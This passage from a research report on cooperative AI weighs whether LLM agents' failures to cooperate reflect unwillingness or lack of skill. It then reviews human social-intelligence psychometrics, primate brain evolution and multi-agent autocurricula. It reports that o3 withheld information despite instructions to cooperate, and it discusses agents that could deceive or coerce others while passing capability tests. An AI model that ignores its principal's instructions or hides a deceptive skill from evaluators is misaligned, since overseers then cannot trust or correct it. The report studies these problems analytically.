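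The results for o3-mini are even harder to explain by unwillingness. Automating requests gives an agent less to do, so it should not lower anyone's score, yet o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ceiling. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained the language of withholding. GPT-5-mini's score also halved. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and perhaps these models could not cope with so many messages. When requests were automatic, o3 handed in only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, and o3-mini 61 per cent. Reluctance to help others does not explain this, because handing in a task earns the agent money. The scores with automated requests therefore reflect both willingness and the ability to handle many messages.

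The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5-mini. It places the model among those that fail to cooperate, based on the automated conditions, but describes it as limited by competence when the step-by-step instructions help. Either problem could explain an unanswered request. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), which studies agents that hold different facts, lists ignoring a request and misunderstanding the rules as separate errors. This is useful for sorting behaviour, but an agent may ignore a request *because* it has misunderstood the rules. According to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), information can also go missing because the message format discards it, the sender does not recognise what is relevant, or the receiver misuses it. All of these failures can occur even when the agents are willing to cooperate.

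The experiment also does not separate willingness from alignment, since all ten agents had the same instructions from the same principal. If o3 understood the rules and withheld information anyway, it was both uncooperative and disobedient. Distinguishing these faults would require agents with different principals. For example, if Ash's agent refused to give Birch's agent a list of customers, it would be uncooperative, but it might be doing what Ash wanted.

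More varied experiments could distinguish some of these explanations. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) separate how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as a channel for messages or a record of past conduct. They propose changing one feature of a situation at a time, and choosing features where rival explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a researcher could tell some agents that their partner will never learn what they did. If these agents help less than the others, the others were probably helping partly because they hoped for something in return.

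A researcher could also describe the partner in two ways that don't affect what the agent stands to gain. If the agent treats the two described partners differently, it apparently cares about one more than the other for that partner's own sake. If it treats them alike, the test is inconclusive, because the agent might care about both equally or about neither. Each test works only if the change affects nothing but what the researcher intended, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several tests that rely on different assumptions.

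They applied the method to current models in a simulated economy, where agents earn credits to pay for their upkeep, and found that similar behaviour came from different mechanisms in different models. They also found that reframing the task or giving the agent a new role could change its behaviour dramatically. A model may therefore have no fixed level of willingness that researchers could measure once and allow for in later tests. It is also unclear whether fictional credits, or the fictional $1,000 that o3 received, work as incentives for a language model the way money does for a person.

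The experiment in which models lost nothing by helping also has more specific limits. It used one kind of office task, five runs for each condition, groups of copies of a single model, and models from 2025. The ranking of the models was much the same in games of 10 and 30 rounds, but newer models may behave differently. Because the models didn't have to bargain or make credible promises to get help, the experiment mostly measured skill at asking for things and finishing work.

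### Skill that an agent does not use

If Birch's agent could work out an excellent trade of loading slots but never proposed one, a test that recorded only its deals would show no skill. *Inter-Agent Influence*, an evaluation of how well agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, calls for "careful disentangling of intent, attempt, and effect" in such tests. An agent that doesn't intend to trade won't attempt to, and even a skilful attempt may have no effect if the partner is stubborn.

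Sourbut and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to estimate their four measures from records of play. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate because the records included payoffs for the agents and the principals. Capability was much harder because it requires comparing what the agents achieved with alternatives that may never appear in the records. Watching the agents together can also mislead. If a car loses the coin toss and keeps the deal by taking the beachfront road, it gets 2 when it could have had 3, so its *individual* capability looks like zero. An observer would need to see how the car drives when it has no deal to keep.

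The researchers could calculate upper limits from records of agents acting alone and together, provided no payoffs were negative. Collective capability is at most the lowest recorded welfare divided by the highest. But this limit can be far above the true value. Suppose the cars have no collective capability, and sometimes both take the Autobahn and sometimes split up by luck. Their average payoff is 3 on some days and 4 on others, so the limit is 0.75, while the true value is 0.

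The simplest way to bring out an unused skill is to ask for it. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) defines capability as what a model can do when asked directly in benign conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do when a user applies pressure. Its scenarios involve civic disputes, where a cooperative answer gives one group practical help without hiding facts or objections that matter to others. Asking directly reveals the skill if the model then does its best. But in the zero-cost experiment, the staff had direct instructions to cooperate, and o3 still fell far short.

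Another way is to give the agent its own reason to use the skill. Automating the replies did this for o3, because every request it made then served its own revenue. It scored 95 per cent, showing a competence that had not been visible in the normal game. Similarly, if Birch's agent never proposes trading slots but haggles expertly over the price of fuel, it can probably understand what another party will accept. It might still be poor at inventing deals that suit both sides, since haggling over a price requires much less invention.

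Researchers can also separate skill from willingness by comparing an agent's results across many situations, because the two produce different patterns. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models success as rising steadily with capability, whereas too much of a propensity can hurt as much as too little. This suggests testing agents on a mix of situations, some in which they should share and others in which they should refuse. An agent that always shares, or never does, will pass only one kind, because passing both requires the skill to tell them apart.

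Even a scale intended to measure only willingness can partly measure skill. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) rates cooperativeness by how much of its stated objective an agent gives up. At the negative end, the agent accepts serious losses to avoid working with others, and at the positive end, it makes increasingly large sacrifices to work with them. At the midpoint, it cooperates exactly as far as the objective justifies. An agent that wants to cooperate to that extent may still miss the midpoint because it misjudges the value of cooperation.

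Training is a more forceful way to bring out a skill. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three models to share, request and use information. Afterwards, the models disclosed more of their private information and disclosed it earlier. In one set of results, the rate of coordination failures fell from 67.8 to 62.0 per cent. The training may have taught the models a new skill, or it may have made them more likely to use one they already had. If a few examples were enough to turn a silent agent into an expert negotiator, the agent probably had the skill already, but after long training nobody could be sure whether it did.

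All these methods are better at showing that an agent has a skill than at showing that it lacks one. This is a minor problem for a firm that wants an agent to find good trades, since it can choose one that has already done so. It becomes serious when the firm wants to be certain an agent *cannot* use the same understanding of others to threaten or deceive them, because an agent that has this skill but has never tried to use it would pass the test.

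## Whether social ability is separate from general intelligence in people

A test meant to measure cooperative skill in AI might measure general capability instead. Psychologists have had the same problem testing people since 1920, when Edward Thorndike proposed that dealing with people and dealing with ideas take different abilities. Many later tests of social ability turned out to measure verbal ability.

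### What a separate ability would look like

Around the start of the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that students who did well in one school subject usually did well in the others (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024, *High-performing teams*). The same is true of mental tests in general. Psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern *g*, or general intelligence.

Psychologists detect g by *factor analysis*. This method finds the hidden quantity, or factor, that accounts for as much of the variation in people's scores as possible, then a second factor that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports that on a varied set of mental tests, the first factor generally accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation and the later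 ones for much less.

A large first factor does not rule out a separate social ability. Suppose psychologists test social ability and reasoning, each once in writing and once in conversation. The table gives invented correlations for three possible results.

| Pair of tests | Separate social ability | One general ability | Two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social (written) and social (spoken) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
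| Reasoning (written) and reasoning (spoken) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Social (written) and reasoning (written) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Social (spoken) and reasoning (spoken) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Each of the other two pairs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| *Variation due to the first factor* | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| *Variation due to the second factor* | 30% | 15% | 30% |

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two conditions for psychologists to check. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same ability agree with each other, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different abilities agree less. Only the first column of results meets both conditions. In the last column, some people are good at written tests and others at talking, whatever the subject. The factors are exactly as large in both columns, so a researcher who looked only at their size could mistake two test methods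 for two abilities.

Unreliable tests can also make one ability look like two. A test's *reliability* is roughly how well its scores would correlate with those from a repeat of the same test. If two tests measure exactly the same thing but each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

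### A century of tests

Thorndike distinguished between academic intelligence for dealing with ideas, mechanical intelligence for dealing with objects, and social intelligence for dealing with people. He defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". Weis and Süß (2005) point out in *Social Intelligence* that this definition covers both understanding and behaviour, whereas most later definitions cover only one.

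In the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, one of the first broad measures, people solved social problems, remembered names and faces, and chose the best ending for a joke. Scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence but did not agree with other measures of social intelligence, so the test failed both of Campbell and Fiske's conditions. *History, Her Story*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in the field up to the early 1960s as "a largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with one ill-conceived test from 1926.

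The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed a theory that divided the intellect into 120 abilities, 30 of them social. He and his colleagues then tested some of the social abilities, mainly with pictures. In one test, people completed a cartoon strip by choosing the missing panel. Guilford's group reported that scores on these tests did not correlate substantially with general ability. But when Riggio and colleagues gave some of the tests alongside a vocabulary test in 1991, all the scores loaded on one factor.

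Two studies reached opposite conclusions. Keating (1978) gave people three written tests of social intelligence and three tests of academic intelligence. The social tests correlated no more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, and they predicted how well people got on socially, as judged by their peers, no better than the academic tests did. Ford and Tisak (1983) instead rated how people behaved in an interview, for example whether they responded appropriately to questions. These ratings correlated more strongly with other measures of social skill than with academic intelligence, and the social measures formed their own factor.

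Weis and Süß suspect that the method of testing explains much of the difference. A written question about a social situation is a structured verbal puzzle, much like a question on an academic test. However, rating behaviour has its own problems. In a study where people played a doctor interviewing a patient, some correlations between their performance and academic intelligence were negative, which is odd for a supposed kind of intelligence. Both studies also relied on interviews, so they may have measured interview skill rather than broader social ability.

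The results of a 1990 study by Brown and Anthony resemble the last column of the table. Brown and Anthony collected test scores, people's ratings of themselves and ratings by their peers. Factor analysis produced one factor for academic intelligence and separate factors for the peer ratings and self-ratings, even though both sets of ratings covered the same social behaviour and personality traits.

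Later researchers measured each ability by several methods to remove the effects of method. Wong and colleagues (1995) tested how well people understood others and rated how they handled a first conversation with someone of the opposite sex. Understanding others correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with skill in the conversation (0.54). Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between understanding and action in language models.

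Other studies of this kind separated academic problem-solving from the ability to think of many interpretations of an ambiguous social scene, but disagreed about whether social knowledge is also separate. Weis and Süß conclude that social intelligence clearly has several parts, which counts against a single social ability but not against separate ones.

### Emotional intelligence

In 1990, Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed a narrower ability, *emotional intelligence*, which they defined as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's emotions, tell them apart, and use this information to guide thought and action. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to AI systems, treats emotional intelligence as a subset of social intelligence.

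Some tests of emotional intelligence set problems and score the answers, while others ask people to rate themselves. Weis and Süß argue that self-ratings suit measuring what people typically do, whereas an ability is the best they can do. In cooperative AI terms, self-ratings come closer to measuring a disposition, and scored problems come closer to measuring a capability. Consistent with this, one questionnaire on social skills correlated substantially with personality traits such as being outgoing.

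Scored tests do not always correlate with one another either. In 1998, Davies, Stankov and Roberts found a correlation of −0.09 between a test of judging people's interactions on video and a test of recognising emotions in faces, although both seem to require reading other people.

MacCann and colleagues (2014) classified emotional intelligence as a broad ability beneath g. In such a hierarchy, g influences several broad abilities, and each of those influences performance on particular tests. People with high g therefore tend to have high emotional intelligence, but two people with equal g can still differ in it. Cooperative intelligence could work the same way in AI, rising with general capability but still varying between equally capable systems.

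### A general factor for groups

Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups also have a general intelligence. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three did five tasks together and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and the second for 18 per cent. In the second study, which had 152 groups, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent.

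A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The score correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence when the two studies were combined. Groups scored higher if their members were better at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

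The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because with only five tasks each factor would account for 20 per cent even if the tasks were completely unrelated. It is also an average, and c accounts for much more of the variation in some tasks than in others. The share for each task is the square of its correlation with c.

| Group task | Correlation with c | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
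| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the general factor explains little of the variation on many tasks. They added that groups that barely tried may have inflated the correlations by doing badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

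Bates and Gupta raised a different objection, which was that the average IQ of a group's members accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups in their studies. Woolley and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent. If Bates and Gupta are right, c mostly measures the individual intelligence of a group's members and is a poor measure of how well they work together.

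The largest defence of c is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and c accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. How members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University (2021), where some of the researchers work, described how members worked together as about twice as important as their skill. But Rowe and colleagues note that all 22 studies came from the same research group and used its own set of tests, and that only about half had been published.

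Outside that set, the results are mixed. Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted better than one, although 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between models. They also describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involved planning, creativity, conflict or mixed motives needed several factors. This counts against a single cooperative ability, since cooperative AI is mainly about mixed-motive situations.

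Some of c's supporters now favour a more complicated structure too. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the data from the 22 studies and found that a hierarchy with three factors (memory, attention and reasoning) fitted better than the alternatives. It fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

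### Team players

A group's score doesn't show what each member contributed. To measure this, Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tested people's individual skills, randomly assigned each person to several teams, and used the skill scores to predict how each team would do. Suppose Ann's teams beat their predictions by an average of 4 points. A talented teammate could explain one such result, but Ann is the only person all the teams have in common. If her teams consistently beat their predictions, she is what the paper calls a "team player".

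Team players scored higher than other people on an established test of social intelligence, but did not differ from them in IQ, personality, education or gender. This is close to the pattern Campbell and Fiske asked for, because two very different measures of social skill agreed and neither just measured IQ. Weidmann and Deming then combined the two measures into a single social skill factor and found that it improved team performance about as much as IQ did. They also saw some signs that team players get their teammates to try harder.

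This is the best psychological evidence that some people have a social ability beyond their general intelligence. But the teams all shared a goal, so it does not show that team players are good at reaching agreements with people whose interests differ from theirs.

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) used the same method to study leaders. Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and also solved six puzzles with AI followers. Every team member had some clues the others lacked. The leader had to collect them by asking questions, then give a probability for each of five answers. In one example, the clues ruled out B, C and D, so the right response was 50 per cent each for A and E. A typical good leader gave those two answers 50 and 33 per cent, while a typical bad leader gave 28 per cent to A and 18 per cent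 to each of the others, not much better than guessing.

Replacing an average leader with a good one (one standard deviation above average, or better than about five people in six) raised a team's performance by about 0.65 standard deviations. The gain was still about 0.55 after the researchers allowed for the leader's own skill at such puzzles, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and typing speed. Good leaders did not talk more, but they asked more questions and their teams took more turns in conversation. Unlike the good team players in the 2021 study, good leaders had higher fluid intelligence, perhaps because a leader had to work out the answer as well as collect the clues.

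People who led human followers well usually led AI followers well too. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for unreliable measurement. Controlling for hard skills such as reasoning lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69. Both tests used the same kind of puzzle, so the result shows that AI followers can stand in for people on that task, not that good leaders would do well on other tasks. Leaders who expressed more positive feelings had better results with human teams, but not with AI teams.

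### From people to language models

Researchers can use these methods on AI systems, but they can't assume that the human results will apply. A factor describes how the members of a population differ. If everyone were equally good at reading faces, no factor analysis would detect that ability, however much people relied on it. AI systems are a different population, and their abilities may group differently.

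Models also differ widely in size, so testing them together is like testing toddlers and adults together. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with more parameters and more training data tend to do better on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. If scores for social understanding and for mathematics each correlate at 0.8 with size, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if nothing else connects them. This may be one reason the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in language models accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, well above the usual range for g. A factor produced by size would be a reason to expect larger models to be better at both skills, but not to expect that training a model in mathematics would make it understand people better.

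Another problem is that Kumar and colleagues' study of cooperative games included only 41 models, whereas Woolley and colleagues studied 192 groups. Some of the models belonged to the same families, and models from different companies are often trained on much of the same text. The 41 models may therefore provide much less independent evidence than 41 unrelated people would.

A test may also measure something different in a model than in a person. People who can predict what someone will do can usually also explain it, because both tasks draw on the same understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that GPT-4o handles social situations well without such a coherent understanding. A good score on one social test may therefore not reliably predict how the model will do on another. Newer models may be different, but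 researchers would have to check before using a test designed for people.

A convincing factor analysis of language models would include many models from different families and measure each social ability in at least two ways, such as written questions and live negotiation. It would also have to test whether the social scores still correlate with one another after controlling for model size and general capability. Kumar and colleagues made this adjustment when they used games to predict teamwork.

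Weidmann and Deming's method may work even better for AI agents than for people. A developer could place copies of Ash's agent in hundreds of randomly chosen teams and erase its memory after each one, so that practice would not affect the results. Because the courier firms' interests only partly agree, the developer would also have to record what Ash received as well as what the team gained.

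## Whether social life made primates intelligent

Psychologists can measure how abilities vary between people, but these measurements do not explain why people have those abilities. Some biologists think that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with one another. If so, general and social intelligence may be the same ability, and it would be a mistake to look for a separate cooperative intelligence. This argument holds only if social life was the main pressure on primate intelligence and that pressure produced a general ability rather than a special talent for dealing with others.

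### Gorillas with little to do

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent two months watching wild gorillas and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. Yet apes reason impressively in laboratories, and natural selection seldom maintains abilities that animals don't need. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) argued that apes need this intelligence to deal with each other. An ape's companions react to whatever it does, so it has to plan like a chess player, considering each possible reply. He thought practical problems did not explain the intelligence, because apes can learn techniques such as fishing for termites by trial and error or by copying. He concluded that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together".

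The primatologist Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, anticipated parts of this argument. In 1966 she proposed that social behaviour was as important to the development of primate intelligence as tool-making and hunting, according to The Scientist's *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*.

Humphrey also described a ratchet. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if outwitting them leads to more offspring, cleverness spreads and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. He expected this to continue until social arguments took up more time than the animals could spare.

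Later researchers developed different parts of the idea. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten emphasised outwitting rivals and called the result *Machiavellian intelligence*. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's *social brain hypothesis* holds that primates live in groups for protection against predators and need large brains to keep those groups together. For example, when some animals want to rest and others still need to feed, some must give way or the group drifts apart. The psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello accept that competition drove primate intelligence in general, but think that cooperation produced what is unique about human thinking. They named this the *Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis*, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

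| Hypothesis | What made intelligence useful | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian intelligence | Outwitting rivals for food and mates | Species with larger brains deceive more |
| Social brain | Keeping a protective group together | Species with a larger neocortex live in larger groups |
| Vygotskian intelligence | Working towards shared goals, in humans | Children outdo apes most clearly at cooperating |
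| Cultural intelligence | Learning from others, in humans | Young children outdo apes at social tasks but not at physical ones |
| Ecological intelligence | Finding food that is scattered or hard to reach | Diet predicts brain size better than group size does |

### Brains, groups and fruit

The *neocortex* is the outer part of the brain, which mammals use for learning and processing information. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar reported that a primate's group size depended on the relative size of its neocortex, while ecological variables showed no such relationship. The fit, across 36 genera, was:

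log(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log(neocortex volume ÷ volume of the rest of the brain)

The ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size, and doubling it multiplied the predicted group size by about ten. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, used this relationship and the human ratio of 4.1 to predict that people live in groups of about 148. This prediction is the source of "Dunbar's number", the popular claim that a person can keep up about 150 relationships.

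The human ratio is about 50 per cent higher than any other primate's, so the prediction goes well beyond the data. The prediction's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 100 to 231, and other measures of the brain gave figures from 108 to 249. Dunbar then looked for real groups of this size. In nine traditional societies with good census data, villages or clans averaged 148 people. But the test was lenient, because he asked only whether any level of grouping matched, and such societies also had camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500.

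In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recounts noticing that two later studies contradicted each other, though each claimed to support the social brain hypothesis. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other in species whose groups contain several males and several females. She and her colleagues collected data on many more species. They also accounted for shared ancestry, which can make closely related species resemble each other. Treating such species as independent exaggerates the evidence, as does treating language models from the same family as independent.

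In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) controlled for body size and ancestry and reported that diet predicted brain size, but neither group size nor mating system did. Fruit-eaters had around 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body size, according to IBTimes' *What primates eat predicts how big their brains will be*. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more intelligence. It also provides more energy than leaves, which helps to fuel a large brain.

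Dunbar accepts that fruit provides the energy for larger brains but denies that it explains why they evolved. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), he argues that brains grew in species that relied on large groups for defence, but that they could grow significantly only if the species ate more fruit. On this view, studies that found no effect of group size inadvertently tested the constraints on brain size rather than the reason brains grew.

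Diet could predict brain size better than social life does even if social life is the reason primates evolved bigger brains, because diet may limit how large a brain a species can support. But among species with similar diets, those with more demanding social lives should still tend to have bigger brains. DeCasien and colleagues took diet into account and found no such effect. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used different methods and a larger sample, and found effects of both diet and social life.

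The answer also depends on how researchers measure the brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. Social life was consistently associated with neocortex size and absolute brain volume, while diet was consistently associated with brain size relative to the body. DeCasien and Dunbar may therefore both be right about what they measured. Chambers and colleagues (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that all their best models for primates included diet, and they also found some support for sociality. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024), the best predictors of whole-brain size were body mass, population density and how far a species travels each day, a combination that doesn't clearly support either the social or the dietary explanation.

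Researchers even disagree about how to fit a line to the data. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), questioned whether the evidence supports a figure of 150. Dunbar, in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His Number Still Counts* (2021), replied that they had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary regression treats one variable as exactly known, whereas his preferred kind allows for error in both. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution* (2025), Dunbar applied both kinds to the same primates. Relative neocortex size explained 9.6 per cent of the variation in group size under ordinary regression, and he reports 74.9 per cent under the other. The correlation between two variables does not depend on which line is fitted to them, so the higher figure must measure something other than how well neocortex size predicts group size.

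Dunbar has better evidence from comparisons within species. More than a dozen brain-imaging studies have found that people and monkeys with larger social networks have a larger default mode network, a brain circuit involved in managing relationships. Differences in ancestry between species cannot explain this correlation. But it doesn't show whether a larger circuit makes it easier to keep friends or an active social life enlarges the circuit.

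In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to go beyond correlations by simulating how human brains would evolve under different mixtures of challenges. In their model, ecological challenges contributed most. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, defend this general approach by arguing that nobody can experiment on an event that happened once, but researchers can model each hypothesis and see which model best fits the fossils. With this method, researchers can compare only the hypotheses that someone has modelled. A newer model makes predictions for six human and prehuman species.

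Results from other animals conflict too. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social hypothesis, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reports evidence against it in octopuses and their relatives. Social life probably contributed to primate brain growth, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

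### Toddlers against apes

Brain size also tells us little about whether social pressure produced a general or a specialised ability. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested behaviour instead, giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six other individuals. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

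| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding a hint about where a reward is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

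The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did about twice as well on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that an analysis of the correlations found no general factor. Both results suggest that social ability is at least partly separate from the ability to solve physical tasks.

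But the size of the social gap depends heavily on the copying task, which each participant tried only three times. Without it, the average gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better at working out hidden causes, such as what made a noise. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human advantage may lie in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Humans also designed and ran the tests, but in earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did no better with another ape as their partner.

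Herrmann and colleagues interpret the results as support for *cultural intelligence*, the idea that young children have special skills for learning from others and use them to acquire language, mathematics and much else. On this account, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Social skill could then be distinct from general ability at age two and still be the main reason adults have so much general ability. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) object in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that this kind of learning appears in only a few primates, so it can't explain why brain size varies across all of them.

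### Magpies in company

Australian magpies provide evidence that social life can affect general ability within a lifetime. Ashton and colleagues tested 56 wild birds from 14 groups of 3 to 12 members. The birds had to reach food by a detour, learn which colour marked food, relearn this when the colours switched, and remember where food was. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that birds good at one task tended to be good at the others, and that birds from larger groups did better overall. Differences in food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the tasks did not explain the result.

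None of these tasks involved another bird, so living in a group may improve more than social skill. Some AI researchers hope that training agents together will have a similar effect. However, Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the common factor is motivation rather than intelligence. A bird that competes with eleven others for food might try harder at the tasks.

The kind of social contact may also matter. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* (2026) found no link between cognitive performance and contact with birds outside the group. It also describes earlier work in which magpies that other group members attacked more often were better at learning which colour marked food, while those that started more fights tended to be worse. Being attacked may teach a bird to notice warning signs, a useful skill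 that has little to do with cooperation.

### The same skill in a thief

Even if social life did enlarge primate brains, the resulting ability is not necessarily cooperative. Dunbar and Shultz report that primates with a relatively larger neocortex deceive each other more often. Lemurs from highly social species are better at stealing than those from less social species, according to Scientific American's *More Friends Make Lemurs Better Thieves*.

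Chimpanzees seem to understand others best when competing with them. *Cooperation and human cognition* (Moll and Tomasello, 2007) describes experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking animal went for the food its rival could not see, and took into account whether the rival had watched someone hide it. But when a helpful person stared at the container that held food, none of six chimpanzees used the hint. Moll and Tomasello think the help made no sense to the chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee that knew where food was would take it.

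In another experiment, three young chimpanzees worked with a person on tasks such as getting food out of a device. They coordinated well, but when the person suddenly stopped, none of them tried to get the person to start again. In a similar experiment with children aged 18 and 24 months, every child tried at least once. This fits Moll and Tomasello's view that humans are unusual in committing themselves to shared goals, although the first experiment tested only three chimpanzees, all raised by humans.

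Dunbar and Shultz reply that Moll and Tomasello underestimate how cooperative other primates are, since a group that protects its members from predators is a form of cooperation. They also argue that the Machiavellian hypothesis can't explain why animals stay in groups where others exploit them. But Humphrey had already pointed out that an animal can benefit both from keeping its group together and from cheating its members. Both require predicting what others will do, so this ability is dual-use, and a history of social pressure does not determine how an animal will use it.

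Humphrey thought that sympathy helped to restrain selfishness. He used "sympathy" to mean a tendency to identify with a social partner and partly adopt its goals. Sympathy is a disposition, and an animal could be very good at predicting others without it.

He also proposed a laboratory test of social skill that should double as a test of high-level intelligence. The animal would have to get what it wanted from a partner that kept changing in response to it, possibly a "social robot" controlled by a computer. It could pass by either tricking the partner or cooperating with it.

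## Whether multi-agent training could produce general intelligence

Humphrey proposed testing an animal's intelligence with a partner that keeps changing in response to the animal. Such a partner could also teach the animal, because each change would give it something new to learn. Some AI researchers have suggested training agents this way, with other learning agents as partners, and hope that it could eventually produce general intelligence.

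### How agents set each other problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with the board game Go. Someone playing alone on the 19-by-19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, does best by placing stones all along the edge. Once they find this solution, they have nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns this into a game that has occupied millions of people for millennia.

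Like Legg and Hutter, Leibo and colleagues think of intelligence as success across many environments. They infer that an agent can become only as intelligent as its environments require, so somebody has to keep building harder and more varied ones. They call this the "problem problem". It might be solved by an *autocurriculum*, a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another by learning.

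Suppose the couriers' agents compete to reach the loading bay first. Ash's agent learns to win by setting off early. Birch's agent now gets less reward for what it used to do, so it tries alternatives and finds a short cut through a narrow alley. To use the alley, it must learn to steer more precisely. Once it can, setting off early is no longer enough for Ash's agent, which has to find another way to win. Both agents explore without setting out to, because each pursues more reward and the other's progress keeps changing which behavior earns it.

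Groups that try to cooperate face a similar sequence of problems. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one generally creates another. If the couriers on a street agree on a rota, for example, each has a reason to let the others check that everyone follows it. They might hire a warden to check, but then someone must make sure that the warden doesn't take bribes.

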